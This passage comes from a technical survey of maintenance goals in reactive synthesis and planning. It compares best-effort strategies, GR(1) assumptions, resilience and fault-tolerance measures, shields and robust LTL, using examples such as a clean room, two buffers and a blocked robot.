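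*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) defines best effort relative to the strategies of the other agents. Under this definition, if the reliable colleague always clears the inbox, the idle clerk's strategy is winning as well as best-effort. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) instead guarantees as many of several goals as possible. A robot might be able to guarantee a visit either to rooms 2 and 3 or to rooms 4 and 5, but not to all four. The clean room has a single goal, which nobody can guarantee, so A and B tie at zero.

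### Best effort against which environment?

One objection is that a judgment of "best effort" is only as reliable as the model of the environment. Policy B is best-effort if users might clean. In a model where they never clean, B is not best-effort, because it leaves a dirty room dirty forever while A might still succeed. The cleaner behaves the same way in both cases, and only the modeler's beliefs about the users differ.

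Aminof and colleagues answer that beliefs about the environment should settle such cases. If one strategy succeeds only in one environment and a second only in another, the goal alone gives no reason to prefer either, but an assumption that rules out one of the environments does. People reason in the same way about the clerk. Leaving the inbox to a colleague is sensible if the colleague clears it, but negligent if there is no colleague.

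A modeler can also use several sets of assumptions about the environment, even contradictory ones, as Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2021) show in *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications*. For the room, a designer could specify one model in which users may clean and another in which they never do, and require best effort under both. Policy A passes and policy B fails. This answers the objection well because a policy can't be justified by the chance that someone else might clean, and the designer doesn't have to claim that nobody ever will.

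Requiring best effort still permits some neglect. The agent that cleans only every tenth time it finds the room dirty is best-effort under both models, since □◇f sets no deadline and cooperative users could always wait. A goal with a deadline and the label *interfered* would exclude this agent, but A guarantees that goal, so best effort is no longer needed.

The spiteful user is harder to exclude. Suppose users follow a fixed timetable that determines who acts at each step and what the users do, regardless of what the agent has done. Then A strictly dominates B, because with any timetable the room is clean under A whenever it is clean under B, and with some timetables only A ever gets it clean. But Aminof and colleagues state their assumptions in LTL, which restricts each sequence of moves separately. Any sequence of moves could come from some timetable, so an LTL assumption that permits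 every timetable permits every sequence, and therefore permits the spiteful user.

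## Fourth answer: assume limits on the environment

In reactive synthesis, designers usually deal with a difficult environment through a conditional specification, which requires the goal to hold only if the environment meets certain assumptions. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) write this as Ass → Gua, where Ass contains the assumptions about the environment and Gua the guarantees the system must provide. An assume-guarantee formula can be achievable even when the goal alone is not. For example, no policy for the two buffers ensures □◇f against every stream of insertions, but Kb ensures it if the insertions pause often enough and for long enough.

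An assumption can also remove too much of the agent's duty. How much duty remains depends on whether the assumption covers the whole future or only the next few steps, and on whether the agent can make it false.

### Inputs, outputs and GR(1)

Synthesis tools divide the basic propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. For an arbiter that shares a resource among clients, requests are inputs and grants are outputs. Only the arbiter can change a grant, so the trace needs no extra label to show who changed it.

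The division helps less with facts that both parties can change. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) treats a robot's skills as outputs and the state of the world as inputs. It separates the inputs the robot can control, such as its own position, from those it cannot, such as an obstacle's position. "The room is clean" fits neither group, because the agent and the users can both change it. If the agent's output is "clean" and the room is dirty a moment later, someone must have interfered. But if the agent waits and the room stays dirty, the trace doesn't show whether a user kept it dirty or nobody did anything. Because the trace shows the cause only in some cases, an assumption about interference still needs the proposition *interfered*.

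Much of this research uses GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of LTL for which synthesis is much cheaper. A GR(1) specification is an implication from assumptions to guarantees, and each side may contain three kinds of condition:

- initial conditions, which describe the start;
- safety constraints of the form □ψ, where ψ relates the present values of the propositions to the next ones;
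- liveness constraints of the form □◇J, where J describes a single moment.

The goal □◇f fits this form as a liveness guarantee. "The agent gets a step infinitely often" fits it as a liveness assumption.

### Three assumptions for the clean room

In the clean room, policy A cleans whenever the room is dirty and policy B always waits, which again counts as a step.

The simplest assumption is that nobody ever interferes, which gives □¬interfered → □f. On the trace clean, dirty, dirty, dirty, …, a user dirties the room and the agent then waits forever. That one interference makes the assumption false, so the implication is vacuously true. On a trace without interference, a room that starts clean stays clean, so the implication is true there too. The formula is therefore true under both A and B, and it requires nothing more of the agent after a single interference.

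A more realistic assumption is that the agent keeps getting windows without interference. Let windowₖ be ○¬interfered ∧ … ∧ ○ᵏ¬interfered, which is true when the agent takes the next k steps. The formula □◇windowₖ → □◇f then requires f to hold infinitely often if there are infinitely many windows. It is false under B, because on the trace above the agent gets infinitely many windows and the room stays dirty.

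However, the agent that cleans only every tenth time it finds the room dirty also satisfies the formula. If a user always dirties the room again as soon as the agent cleans it, and the agent waits nine times before each cleaning, the agent takes ten of every eleven steps, yet the room is clean in only one state out of eleven. An agent with unlimited memory could do worse by waiting once after the first mess, twice after the second, four times after the third, and so on. It wastes a finite number of windows each time, so f still returns infinitely often. The idle clerk also satisfies the formula, because the reliable colleague makes □◇f true.

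For the two buffers, the same formula is true of Kb with k = 6 but not with k = 5. After five undisturbed steps from ⟨3,3⟩, the world is in ⟨1,2⟩. An insertion, a move by the agent and two more insertions then lead back to ⟨3,3⟩ without buffer 1 ever being empty.

To stop the agent from wasting windows, the specification has to renew its demand at each one:

□(windowₖ → Step[k](f))

The formula requires that whenever the next k steps are all the agent's, f holds now or at some point during them. With k = 1, the agent that waits nine times violates the formula the first time it waits in a dirty room. Written without the arrow, this is the corrected formula for labelled traces, so it matches k-maintainability as long as the agent can always wait.

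The table compares the three formulas for k = 1 and a room that starts clean.

| Formula | Policy A | Cleans every tenth time | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| □¬interfered → □f | true | true | true |
| □◇window₁ → □◇f | true | true | false |
| □(window₁ → Step[1](f)) | true | false | false |

The renewed demand can also be expressed in GR(1) with a counter. The counter goes up by one when the agent steps from one undesired state to another, and it resets to zero after any other step. The safety guarantee is that the counter stays below k.

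An assume-guarantee formula can thus express k-maintainability, but only if the assumption is inside the □ and covers the next k steps. The more common form, which makes one assumption about the whole trace, is weaker.

### The agent that makes the assumption fail

Another problem is that a system can satisfy Ass → Gua by forcing the environment to violate Ass. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard or by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes.

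In their worked example, a system must grant every request in the next step. The example assumes that the environment makes requests infinitely often and never repeats one before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, then after its first request the environment must either stay silent forever, which violates the first assumption, or repeat the request too early, which violates the second. The system therefore satisfies its specification by doing nothing.

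Synthesis tools do produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze with three columns and two rows. A robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The only obstacle is another robot, which is assumed to visit the other two corners infinitely often. Both robots have to pass through the middle column, so a sensible robot would wait for the obstacle to go through and then cross.

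The GR(1) tool slugs found a different strategy. Once the obstacle has moved to the upper row, the robot drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false. The robot never reaches the upper left corner, but its strategy is formally correct.

A maintaining agent could exploit the window assumption in the same way. Suppose a clerk answers every request with an automatic message asking the customer to write again, and the model makes customers reply before the clerk can act again. The clerk then never gets two steps in a row. With k = 2 there are no windows, so both formulas about windows are true although the inbox is never empty. The clerk does not satisfy the definition of k-maintainability, because sending messages never empties an inbox. The formulas and the definition give different results here because the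 model forces the environment to act. In Baral and colleagues' model, environment actions are always optional. If the clerk can always wait or send another message, some trace has no replies, and the renewed formula is false of that trace.

One repair changes the meaning of the implication. As Bloem and colleagues explain, GR(1) synthesis requires a system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The system in their example therefore can't withhold a grant that is due in the next step. If the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, the system can still withhold it, because there is no particular moment at which it breaks the guarantee. The assumptions in the maze are also liveness constraints, so this repair doesn't help there.

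A stricter repair is to accept an assumption only if the environment can fulfil it whatever the system does. A designer can check this by swapping the two roles and running synthesis for the environment. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. It would rule out the assumption in the maze, because the robot can block the obstacle, even though the robot has a good strategy.

Majumdar and colleagues instead require the strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that after every finite history the environment can still meet its liveness assumptions. This property has the form AG EF, applied to the assumptions instead of the goal, so no LTL formula can express it.

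Their algorithm finds the sensible strategy in the maze, which needs 46 states, compared with 10 for the blocking strategy. On all the larger mazes they tried, the standard algorithm again returned a strategy that blocked the obstacle. They then let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. For the smallest maze, the standard strategy grew to 35 states and the non-conflicting one to 50, which suggests that much of the original difference in size came from the standard strategy not doing the task.

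The requirement would also exclude the clerk who provokes replies, since no future contains a window of two steps. But it assumes a very flexible environment. If the obstacle has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right, the robot's non-conflicting strategy may still block it. The requirement also fails to exclude lazy policies. Policy B is non-conflicting because it never prevents the users from leaving the room alone.

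### Four aims

Bloem and colleagues propose four aims for a system that works under assumptions:

- **Be Correct:** fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- **Don't Be Lazy:** fulfil the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never Give Up:** if success is not certain, still try to succeed when the environment allows it.
- **Cooperate:** where possible, let the environment fulfil its assumptions, or help it to.

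One example of laziness is a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. When one plane too many arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy the implication. It would be better to respond a little more slowly or turn away one plane. Never Give Up also applies to this system. It may be able to handle more than 100 planes as long as they don't all signal an emergency together, so it should still try to serve them even if it couldn't handle the worst case.

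In the clean room, policy A meets all four aims. It cleans at every opportunity, whatever the users have done before, and it never provokes them. Under the assumption that nobody ever interferes, policy B is correct and does not hinder anyone, but it is lazy and gives up.

The survey compares eleven approaches and finds that none meets all four aims:

| Approach | What it offers | Where it falls short |
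|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | correctness under the assumptions | no duties once they fail, and the system may cause the failure |
| Strict GR(1) implication | safety guarantees last as long as the safety assumptions | still treats the environment as an adversary |
| Error resilience | full guarantees despite some violations | no help with other violations |
| Robust synthesis | small violations cause only small failures | considers only the worst case, so it can be lazy in a friendlier environment |
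| Quantitative synthesis | a choice of the best system by some measure | most methods consider only the worst case |
| Computed assumptions | conditions that make the goal achievable | no duties once those conditions fail |
| Best-effort strategies | attempts even where success is uncertain | no extra credit for meeting the guarantees after the assumptions fail |
| Fallback to a human | an early request for an operator to step in | suits only settings that have an operator |
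| Markov decision processes | the highest probability of success | may lose to an adversary |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | components that work with any partner that meets its own specification | no duties towards a partner that does not |
| Rational synthesis | cooperation among components with their own goals | may fail if another component changes its strategy |

Most of these gaps arise either because a method prepares for an adversary and ignores the chance that the environment might help, or because it relies on assumptions about the environment and requires little of the system when they fail. Bloem and colleagues doubt that a single perfect method exists, since the right balance may depend on the application.

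### Assumptions that exclude as little as possible

An assumption can also be needlessly strong. This matters most when several components are still under design, because an assumption about one becomes a requirement its designer must meet. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) therefore computes assumptions with three properties. It models the system and its environment as players who move along the edges of a graph.

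- An assumption is sufficient if the system can meet its goal under it from every position where the two players could succeed together.
- It is implementable if the environment can fulfil it whatever the system does.
- It is permissive if every play that meets the goal also satisfies the assumption.

An assumption is permissive if it never rules out a successful way of working together. In the clean room, □◇window₁ is not permissive. Users might dirty and clean the room by turns without ever leaving the agent a step in which to act. The goal □◇f is then met, but the assumption is false.

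A permissive alternative is to assume that if the room is dirty infinitely often, then infinitely often, while it is dirty, either a user cleans it or the agent gets a step. This is sufficient because policy A uses any such step to clean. The users can always satisfy the assumption by letting the agent act. The assumption also holds whenever the room keeps getting dirty and clean again, since only a user or the agent can clean it.

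Anand and colleagues build their assumptions from a few simple restrictions on the environment's moves. An unsafe edge is a move the environment must never make, and a co-live edge is one it may make only finitely often. A live group is a set of moves such that, if the environment has infinitely many chances to make one of them, it must do so infinitely often. The assumption for the clean room is a live group with two moves. More complicated goals also need live groups that apply only under a condition.

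On 230 benchmark games, their tool, SIMPA, took 65 seconds on average and always finished within the one-hour limit. They compared it with their own re-implementation of an earlier tool, GIST, which ran out of time on 59 games and found no sufficient assumption for another 20. GIST can require specific moves but cannot express the requirement that at least one of several moves be taken, and some games have no sufficient assumption of that simpler kind.

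*Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) extends the method to several components that negotiate contracts. Component p's contract has the form Ψₚ ∧ (Ψ₋ₚ → Φₚ), where Φₚ is its own goal, Ψₚ is what it must do to help the others, and Ψ₋ₚ is what they must do to help it. Because Ψₚ is outside the implication, p must satisfy it even if the others violate Ψ₋ₚ, whereas a plain assume-guarantee formula would no longer require this.

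Nayak applies such contracts to a robot arm that takes turns with a person to place blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot has to ensure that, again and again, most cells are occupied and no two neighbouring cells are both occupied. The person has a goal that the robot doesn't know, such as forming a diagonal. The robot adapts its moves to the person's as far as the contract allows. It asks for help, such as removing a certain block, only if the person's behaviour would otherwise stop its progress. The robot is certain to meet its goal if the person eventually does what it asks.

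This is a more considerate way to maintain a condition than fighting over it, but permissiveness does not make an agent act promptly. The live-group assumption for the clean room still concerns the whole future, so an agent that cleans every tenth time still satisfies the goal □◇f.

### Revising a false assumption

Once a safety assumption has failed, a plain implication no longer constrains the agent. Some recent systems then replace the assumption with a weaker one. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter that gives two clients access to a shared connection, called a bus. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both clients access at once, and never grant access while the bus is locked. The original assumption is □a, where a means that the bus is not locked, so it fails when someone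 locks the bus.

An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access while the bus is locked. Georgescu and colleagues search a wider range of repairs for one that keeps more of the specification. They propose □◇a, which requires only that the bus always become available again, and show that the arbiter can then keep all its original guarantees. Across five case studies, their method also found repairs that preserved every guarantee.

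Their other proposal for the arbiter is □((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a), where g₁ and g₂ are the two grants. This assumption allows the bus to be locked only while neither client has access. But it is logically equivalent to the guarantee that the arbiter never grants access while the bus is locked. The arbiter can therefore make the assumption false by granting access while the bus is locked, and the plain implication is then true whichever other guarantees it breaks. If the bus stays locked while a request is waiting, this is the only way to satisfy the implication. □◇a is safer because the arbiter has no influence on whether the bus is locked.

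Meng and Kress-Gazit revise assumptions while a robot is working. A monitor compares each step with the safety assumptions. If a step violates one, the system adds only that step to the permitted behaviour, replacing □ψ with □(ψ ∨ observed step), and tries to synthesize a new strategy from the current state. If none exists, it searches for new skills that would make the task possible again. An earlier method prompted the user for another assumption, such as that an obstacle would keep moving out of the way. The robot then waited for that to happen.

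They tested the system on a mobile robot that carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table, depending on whether the cup is empty or full. During one run they caused three violations:

| Violation | Relaxing the assumption | Finding new skills | New strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appears where the robot meant to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s | puts the block elsewhere |
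| The cup becomes empty on the way to assembly | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s | takes the cup back to be filled |
| A cone blocks the route | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s | takes another route |

Searching for skills takes most of the time and becomes impractical when there are many states. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to propose the skills. Because a plausible suggestion may still leave the robot unable to finish its task, a synthesis tool checks whether the task is achievable with the proposed skills. If it isn't, the language model receives an explanation of what went wrong and tries again. The paper demonstrates this on twelve violations in workspaces of different sizes.

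These robots meet the aim Don't Be Lazy more fully than a fixed implication requires, because they attempt the same task again after a violation. However, Meng and Kress-Gazit's system cannot recover from some violations. One is a fault in the robot's low-level control, which no new plan can correct. Another occurs when the robot must never share a region with an obstacle and the obstacle moves into the robot's region. The safety constraint is then false, and no new skill can repair the task from that state. A maintenance goal would instead require the robot to get clear of the obstacle within k undisturbed steps, which it may well be able to do.

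## How should interference be measured?

Everyone so far agrees that interference can excuse an agent, but they don't agree on how to measure interference. The two-buffer policy Kb copes with a few insertions and fails against an endless stream of them. To know how much interference Kb can tolerate, a designer has to decide what to count, and different counts can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

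### Counting steps, with and without interruptions

The k in k-maintainability counts undisturbed steps. Kb needs six, but that figure doesn't show what a single insertion during those six steps costs.

Nakamura and colleagues' (k,l)-supportability fills this gap. A policy satisfies it if every run from every state in the closure reaches a desired state within k steps, whenever at most l of those k steps are environment actions. With l = 0 this is k-maintainability, and with l = k it amounts to stabilizability, provided that waiting counts as a step and the system never halts.

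For the two buffers, the smallest k for Kb is 6 + 3l. An insertion takes one step and adds at most two to the number of undisturbed steps Kb still needs, so it delays Kb by at most three steps. From ⟨3,3⟩, the environment can cause the full delay every time, because after Kb processes one object and moves another to reach ⟨2,3⟩, an insertion leads back to ⟨3,3⟩.

| Insertions allowed (l) | Steps needed (k) | Insertions as a share of steps |
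|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 1 | 9 | 11% |
| 4 | 18 | 22% |
| 10 | 36 | 28% |

The share approaches one third but never reaches it. One third is exactly the share of insertions in Kb's endless cycle.

A database designer can use these figures to admit more requests. If each step takes five seconds, the older rule of one outside action every thirty seconds admits three evenly spaced actions in ninety seconds. The row with l = 4 allows four in any ninety seconds, even if they arrive together, and buffer 1 is still empty at some point in each such period.

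Allowing one interruption can also reverse a comparison. On the road map where the environment can push an agent on the short road back to the start, k-maintainability favors the short road because it takes two steps without interference, while the long road takes three. With up to l interruptions, the short road takes up to 2 + 2l steps, while the long road still takes three because the environment doesn't interfere there. One interruption therefore raises the short road's maximum to four steps and makes the long road better. The designer still has to choose l, and that choice determines which road is preferred.

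### A total number of faults

Researchers in planning have used a different count, the number of actions that fail. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, observe that uncertainty often comes from rare errors in otherwise predictable actions, and that normally no action is certain to succeed. They give each action a primary effect, which is what it normally does, and secondary effects, which are the ways it can fail. An n-fault-tolerant plan reaches its goal on every run with at most n failures. They compare such a plan to a twin-engined aircraft, which can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not of both. Their formal version adds a counter to the state that rises by one with each failure, and no further failures can occur once it reaches n.

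An insertion can count as a failure, since the agent tries to move an object and a new one arrives instead. Kb is then n-fault-tolerant for every n, because it empties buffer 1 from ⟨3,3⟩ within 6 + 3n steps. It is still not a strong plan, because a strong plan must succeed however many insertions occur. In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, a later paper with the same main title, Domshlak places fault tolerance between the "extreme optimism" of classical planning about outcomes and the "extreme pessimism" of contingent planning.

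(k,l)-supportability covers every state in the closure, whereas a fault-tolerant plan starts from one known state. Two policies can therefore tie on (k,l)-supportability but differ when started from a particular state. Suppose both buffers start empty. The worst state under the cautious policy, which clears buffer 2 before each move, is then ⟨3,1⟩, from which it needs 6 + 3l steps. Kb needs the same number from its own worst state, ⟨3,3⟩, so the two policies tie. (If the world could also start in ⟨3,3⟩, the cautious policy would need 8 + 3l.) But a burst of three insertions into the empty system leads to ⟨3,0⟩. From there, with n further insertions, Kb needs at most 3 + 3n steps, while the cautious policy may need 5 + 3n. A designer who expects occasional bursts into an empty system should therefore prefer Kb.

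Jensen and colleagues' plans reach a goal once. For agents that run forever, Dallal, Neider and Tabuada proposed games with disturbances and solved the case where the agent must avoid certain states. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended the solution to a much wider range of goals, including □◇f. In these games, an agent and an opponent move a token around a graph. Extra arcs, called disturbance edges, lead out of the agent's states, and a disturbance may override any move the agent makes. Disturbances are rare events that the opponent doesn't control, and the model assumes nothing about how often they occur.

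The resilience of a state is the smallest number of disturbances that can defeat the agent's best strategy from that state. Two values rank above every finite number. A state has resilience ω if the agent can win despite any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many, and ω + 1 if it can win despite infinitely many.

Neider and colleagues illustrate the scale with a father who repeatedly asks Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If Alice goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so the value is ω + 1. If she sends her brother Bob, their father may get angry, which she can accept as long as it happens only finitely often, so the value is ω. If she sends her younger brother Charlie, a single dropped jug is a disaster, so the value is 1.

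With insertions as disturbances, the empty state ⟨0,0⟩ has a different resilience for each goal:

| Goal for buffer 1 | Resilience |
|---|---|
| always empty | 1 |
| never full | 3 |
| empty infinitely often | ω |
| less than full infinitely often | ω + 1 |

The values ω and ω + 1 match the division between maintainable and stabilizable goals. Suppose a policy without memory maintains f for some k. After the last of finitely many disturbances, the world is in a state of the closure, from which the agent keeps returning to f without further interference, so □◇f is true. Conversely, every state in the closure can arise after finitely many disturbances, so a policy that achieves □◇f despite any finite number of them must reach f undisturbed from each of these states. Therefore, f is maintainable for some k exactly when a policy can achieve □◇f despite any finite number of disturbances, provided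 that the disturbances are the environment's actions and waiting counts as a step.

This version also handles the idle clerk correctly. If the colleague's help counts as a disturbance, it may never come, so a clerk who does nothing about a full inbox loses without any disturbance. The scale does not measure speed, however. The agent that cleans only every tenth time it finds the room dirty survives any finite number of disturbances, just as policy A does.

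Neider and colleagues compute the finite values by working backwards from losing states. Suppose buffer 1 triggers a permanent shutdown when it fills up. The shutdown state gets the value 0. A state with two objects in buffer 1 gets 1 because it is one insertion away from shutdown, a state with one object gets 2, and a state with none gets 3. The algorithm alternates this step with another that finds states from which the agent must either lose or enter a state with a known value. For example, an agent whose only route to its goal runs past a ditch has to risk falling in. To find the states with resilience ω + 1, the algorithm solves a modified game in which the opponent decides when disturbances occur.

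The procedure adds only polynomial overhead to solving the game without disturbances, and the best strategy needs no extra memory. Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann extend the measure in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* to games with a stack of unlimited height, which could represent an inbox without a size limit.

### Faults with pauses between them

The total number of interferences is a poor measure for a system that recovers from them. Three insertions in a row fill an empty buffer 1, so the goal of never filling it has resilience 3, but the same number of insertions spaced a year apart does no harm.

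Ehlers and Topcu's k-resilience (2014) allows for recovery. *Shield Synthesis*, by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, describes it as tolerance of bursts of up to k glitches. The count restarts after a long enough period without glitches.

Kb can maintain the goal of never filling buffer 1 when insertions come in bursts of two, if four undisturbed steps follow each burst. Two insertions into an empty buffer 1 leave at most two objects there. Kb takes longest from ⟨2,3⟩, where it needs four steps to empty buffer 1. Buffer 1 is then empty before the next burst, so Kb can handle any total number of insertions that follow this pattern.

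The choice of count also affects how much a synthesized system does. Pandya and Wakankar (2019) define a family of conditions on past violations of an assumption in *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers*. A controller must keep its commitment whenever the chosen condition holds. They tested the conditions on a mine pump controller and a four-client arbiter that must answer within three cycles, assuming that at most two clients make requests at once.

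The table gives the share of time each controller kept its commitment under random inputs. K is 1 and B is 3 for the arbiter, and K is 2 and B is 8 for the pump.

| The controller must keep its commitment if | Arbiter | Mine pump |
|---|---|---|
| no stretch of B cycles, at any time so far, had more than K violations | 0% | 0% |
| at most K violations have occurred since the last B cycles without any | 54% | 0.1% |
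| at most K violations occurred in the last B cycles | 77% | 0.3% |
| the assumption holds now | 69% | 99.7% |

The condition in the first row covers the whole past, so after one bad period the controller never has to meet its requirement again. Under random inputs, such a period will eventually occur. The last two rows rank in opposite order on the two systems, so neither count is better in general. Pandya and Wakankar prove that a weaker condition on the environment gives a stronger guarantee, and they advise designers to use the weakest condition for which a controller exists. Neither system had a controller when no condition was imposed.

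These figures are for controllers that do only what the condition requires. When the synthesis tool also made them keep the commitment as often as possible, they all kept it more than 99% of the time. In that case, the choice of measure affects what a designer can guarantee more than it affects average performance.

*Shield Synthesis* uses k differently again, to limit the length of a recovery. A shield is a small component that watches the output of a larger design and corrects any output that would break a critical rule. Here the disturbance comes from the design. After a violation, a k-stabilizing shield may depart from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps. If the design breaks a rule again during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the design's output.

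In one test, a faulty traffic-light controller switched the green light directly from a farm road to a highway. The shield inserted the missing step, in which both lights are red, and then let the controller continue, so k = 1 was enough. The paper also describes a variant in which a second violation restarts the k steps instead of triggering the fail-safe mode. In k-maintainability, interrupting the agent also restarts the k steps.

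### Failure in proportion to interference

A designer who cannot set a limit on interference in advance can still require the agent's failures to stay in proportion to it. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, call a system robust if finitely many violations of its safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of its safety guarantees.

One example is an arbiter that must grant every request in the next step and never give two clients access at once, on the assumption that two requests never coincide. A standard synthesis tool produced an arbiter that stops granting anything after a single pair of simultaneous requests. The robust version drops one of the two requests, grants the other, and then works normally. In many practical cases, the robust systems made fewer errors than their environments did. However, the synthesized program for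 ten clients grew from 1,072 lines to 90,215.

Suppose that, in the two-buffer example, each insertion counts as a violation by the environment and each state in which buffer 1 is occupied counts as a failure by the agent. If buffer 1 starts empty, n insertions cause at most 3n − 1 failures under Kb, because they add at most 2n to the number of steps Kb needs and at most n − 1 of them arrive while buffer 1 is already occupied. If the agent does nothing, one insertion causes a failure in every state from then on.

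This test is stricter than k-maintainability in one respect. The agent that alternately switches a lamp on and off 1-maintains the condition that the lamp is on, but the lamp is off infinitely often even without interference. But any agent passes the test if insertions continue forever, even at a rate of one a year. The bound of three failures per insertion is more informative because it still limits failures when insertions are rare but never end.

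Robust LTL, a logic by Tabuada and Neider, replaces "finite or infinite" with grades. The formula □f is either fully true or false to one of four degrees:

1. f holds from some point on.
2. f holds infinitely often.
3. f holds at least once.
4. f never holds.

An implication is fully true only if the grade of its conclusion is at least as good as that of its premise. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann use this rule in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* to require that minor violations of an assumption cause only minor violations of a guarantee.

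Suppose the assumption is "there is never an insertion", the guarantee is "buffer 1 is always empty", and the system starts in ⟨0,0⟩. If insertions occur but eventually stop, the guarantee gets the same grade as the assumption under Kb, since both hold from some point on. In the endless cycle, steps without insertions occur infinitely often, but buffer 1 is empty only at the start, so the implication gets only the grade "at least once". The idle agent gets the same grade after a single insertion, because buffer 1 was empty at the start and never is again. Kb and the idle agent therefore tie when judged by their worst traces.

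Nayak and colleagues object to worst-case judgments of this kind and propose adaptive strategies, which, after every history, secure the best grade the agent can still guarantee. In their example, the agent can at first guarantee only that p holds infinitely often. If the opponent makes a certain bad move, the agent can guarantee that p holds from some point on. An adaptive strategy then secures this stronger result, but an ordinary winning strategy may not. A strongly adaptive strategy also gives the opponent as many chances as possible to make such mistakes, but one does not always exist.

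This doesn't help with the buffers if the environment can resume insertions after any pause. A pause then never improves what the agent can guarantee, so the idle agent counts as adaptive too. The grades suit opponents whose mistakes are irreversible, but a maintaining agent usually has to use chances that may disappear.

### What the designer has to know

All these measures require a list of the things that can go wrong. They differ in what else a designer must know before concluding that the agent will actually succeed:

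| Measure | Further knowledge needed |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed steps | a window of k steps will come |
| At most l interferences in k steps | how densely interferences can cluster |
| Total number of faults | an upper limit on the total, or that faults eventually stop |
| Bursts with recovery | the largest burst and the shortest pause |
| Finitely many failures for finitely many violations | violations eventually stop |
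| Expected time to success | the probability of each disturbance |

For a system with an admission mechanism, such as a database, (k,l)-supportability is the best fit because the designer can enforce the limit instead of predicting it. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such mechanism, so a count of faults is less demanding there because it doesn't require an estimate of how often faults occur.

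Even the list of possible disturbances can be hard to obtain. Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020) note that earlier work on resilience takes disturbance edges as given, while their method adds them to an abstract model automatically. Using probabilities requires even more knowledge and makes planning harder. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* reports that including possible errors greatly slows standard planning algorithms, because many more states become reachable. Its remedy is to plan for a limited number of faults and keep planning while the agent acts.

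*AI Harness* (2026) combines two standards for agents built on foundation models, such as large language models. In its setup, the foundation model proposes an action, a surrounding system decides whether to intervene, and a disturbance may follow. The agent must stay within a set of acceptable states under every sequence of proposals and disturbances that the setup allows. It must also reach the goal, either with probability one and in finite expected time in an environment whose randomness the designer has specified, or under a separately stated worst-case test.

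Kb makes progress by the probabilistic standard even when insertions are frequent. Suppose each step is an insertion with probability one half whenever buffer 1 has room. The agent then takes any six consecutive steps with probability at least 1/64, and six such steps are always enough to empty buffer 1. The expected time until buffer 1 is empty is therefore at most 6 × 64 = 384 steps, although the endless cycle remains possible.

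The same standard also accepts an idle agent if someone else does the work often enough. With the probabilities used earlier for the clean room, a dirty room becomes clean with probability 0.55 per step under policy A and 0.05 under policy B. Both succeed with probability one, but A takes 1.8 steps on average and B takes 20. To exclude B, the designer must limit the expected time to fewer than 20 steps.

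## Must the agent prevent, repair, or only do no harm?

Measures of interference describe what the environment may do to a condition f. A specification also has to settle what the agent owes in return, and researchers use the word "maintain" for three different demands:

- The agent never makes f false by its own action.
- The agent prevents others from making f false when it can foresee the danger.
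- The agent makes f true again after something has made it false.

A maintenance goal can require the agent to do no harm, to prevent damage, or to repair it. A cleaner can meet one of these requirements without the others. One who never enters the room does no harm to it, and one who lays a doormat prevents some of the dirt but may never sweep up the rest. k-maintainability, which requires the agent to reach f within k undisturbed steps, mainly demands repair, so it largely leaves out the other two.

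### The cleaner who dirties the room

The definition of maintenance by Baral and colleagues covers how soon the agent reaches a desired state, but not who caused the world to leave one. Suppose the only one who ever enters a room is a cleaner, who cleans it when it is dirty and walks through it in muddy boots when it is clean. The room alternates between clean and dirty forever, yet this policy 1-maintains a clean room because the cleaner never needs more than one step to reach a clean state.

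Policy A, which cleans a dirty room and waits in a clean one, has the same k as the muddy policy. Without interference, the room stays clean under A but is clean only half the time under the muddy policy. Larger values of k permit worse behavior, because an undisturbed agent needs to be in a desired state only once in every k + 1 states. An agent that 6-maintains f may therefore leave f false in six states out of seven.

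The gap is most serious when someone pays for repairs. If each cleaning earns a fee, an undisturbed cleaner who follows policy A earns nothing after the first cleaning, while the cleaner in muddy boots earns a fee every two steps. Both meet the specification.

Labelled traces can express the missing demand. With the proposition *interfered*, which is true in a state that the environment has just produced, it is

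□(f → ○(f ∨ interfered)).

Whenever f holds, it must still hold one step later unless the environment took that step. The formula is false of the muddy cleaner. It is true under policy B, which always waits, so it cannot replace the demand for repair. All four combinations are possible:

| Policy | No harm | Repair within one step |
|---|---|---|
| A: cleans a dirty room, waits in a clean one | yes | yes |
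| B: always waits | yes | no |
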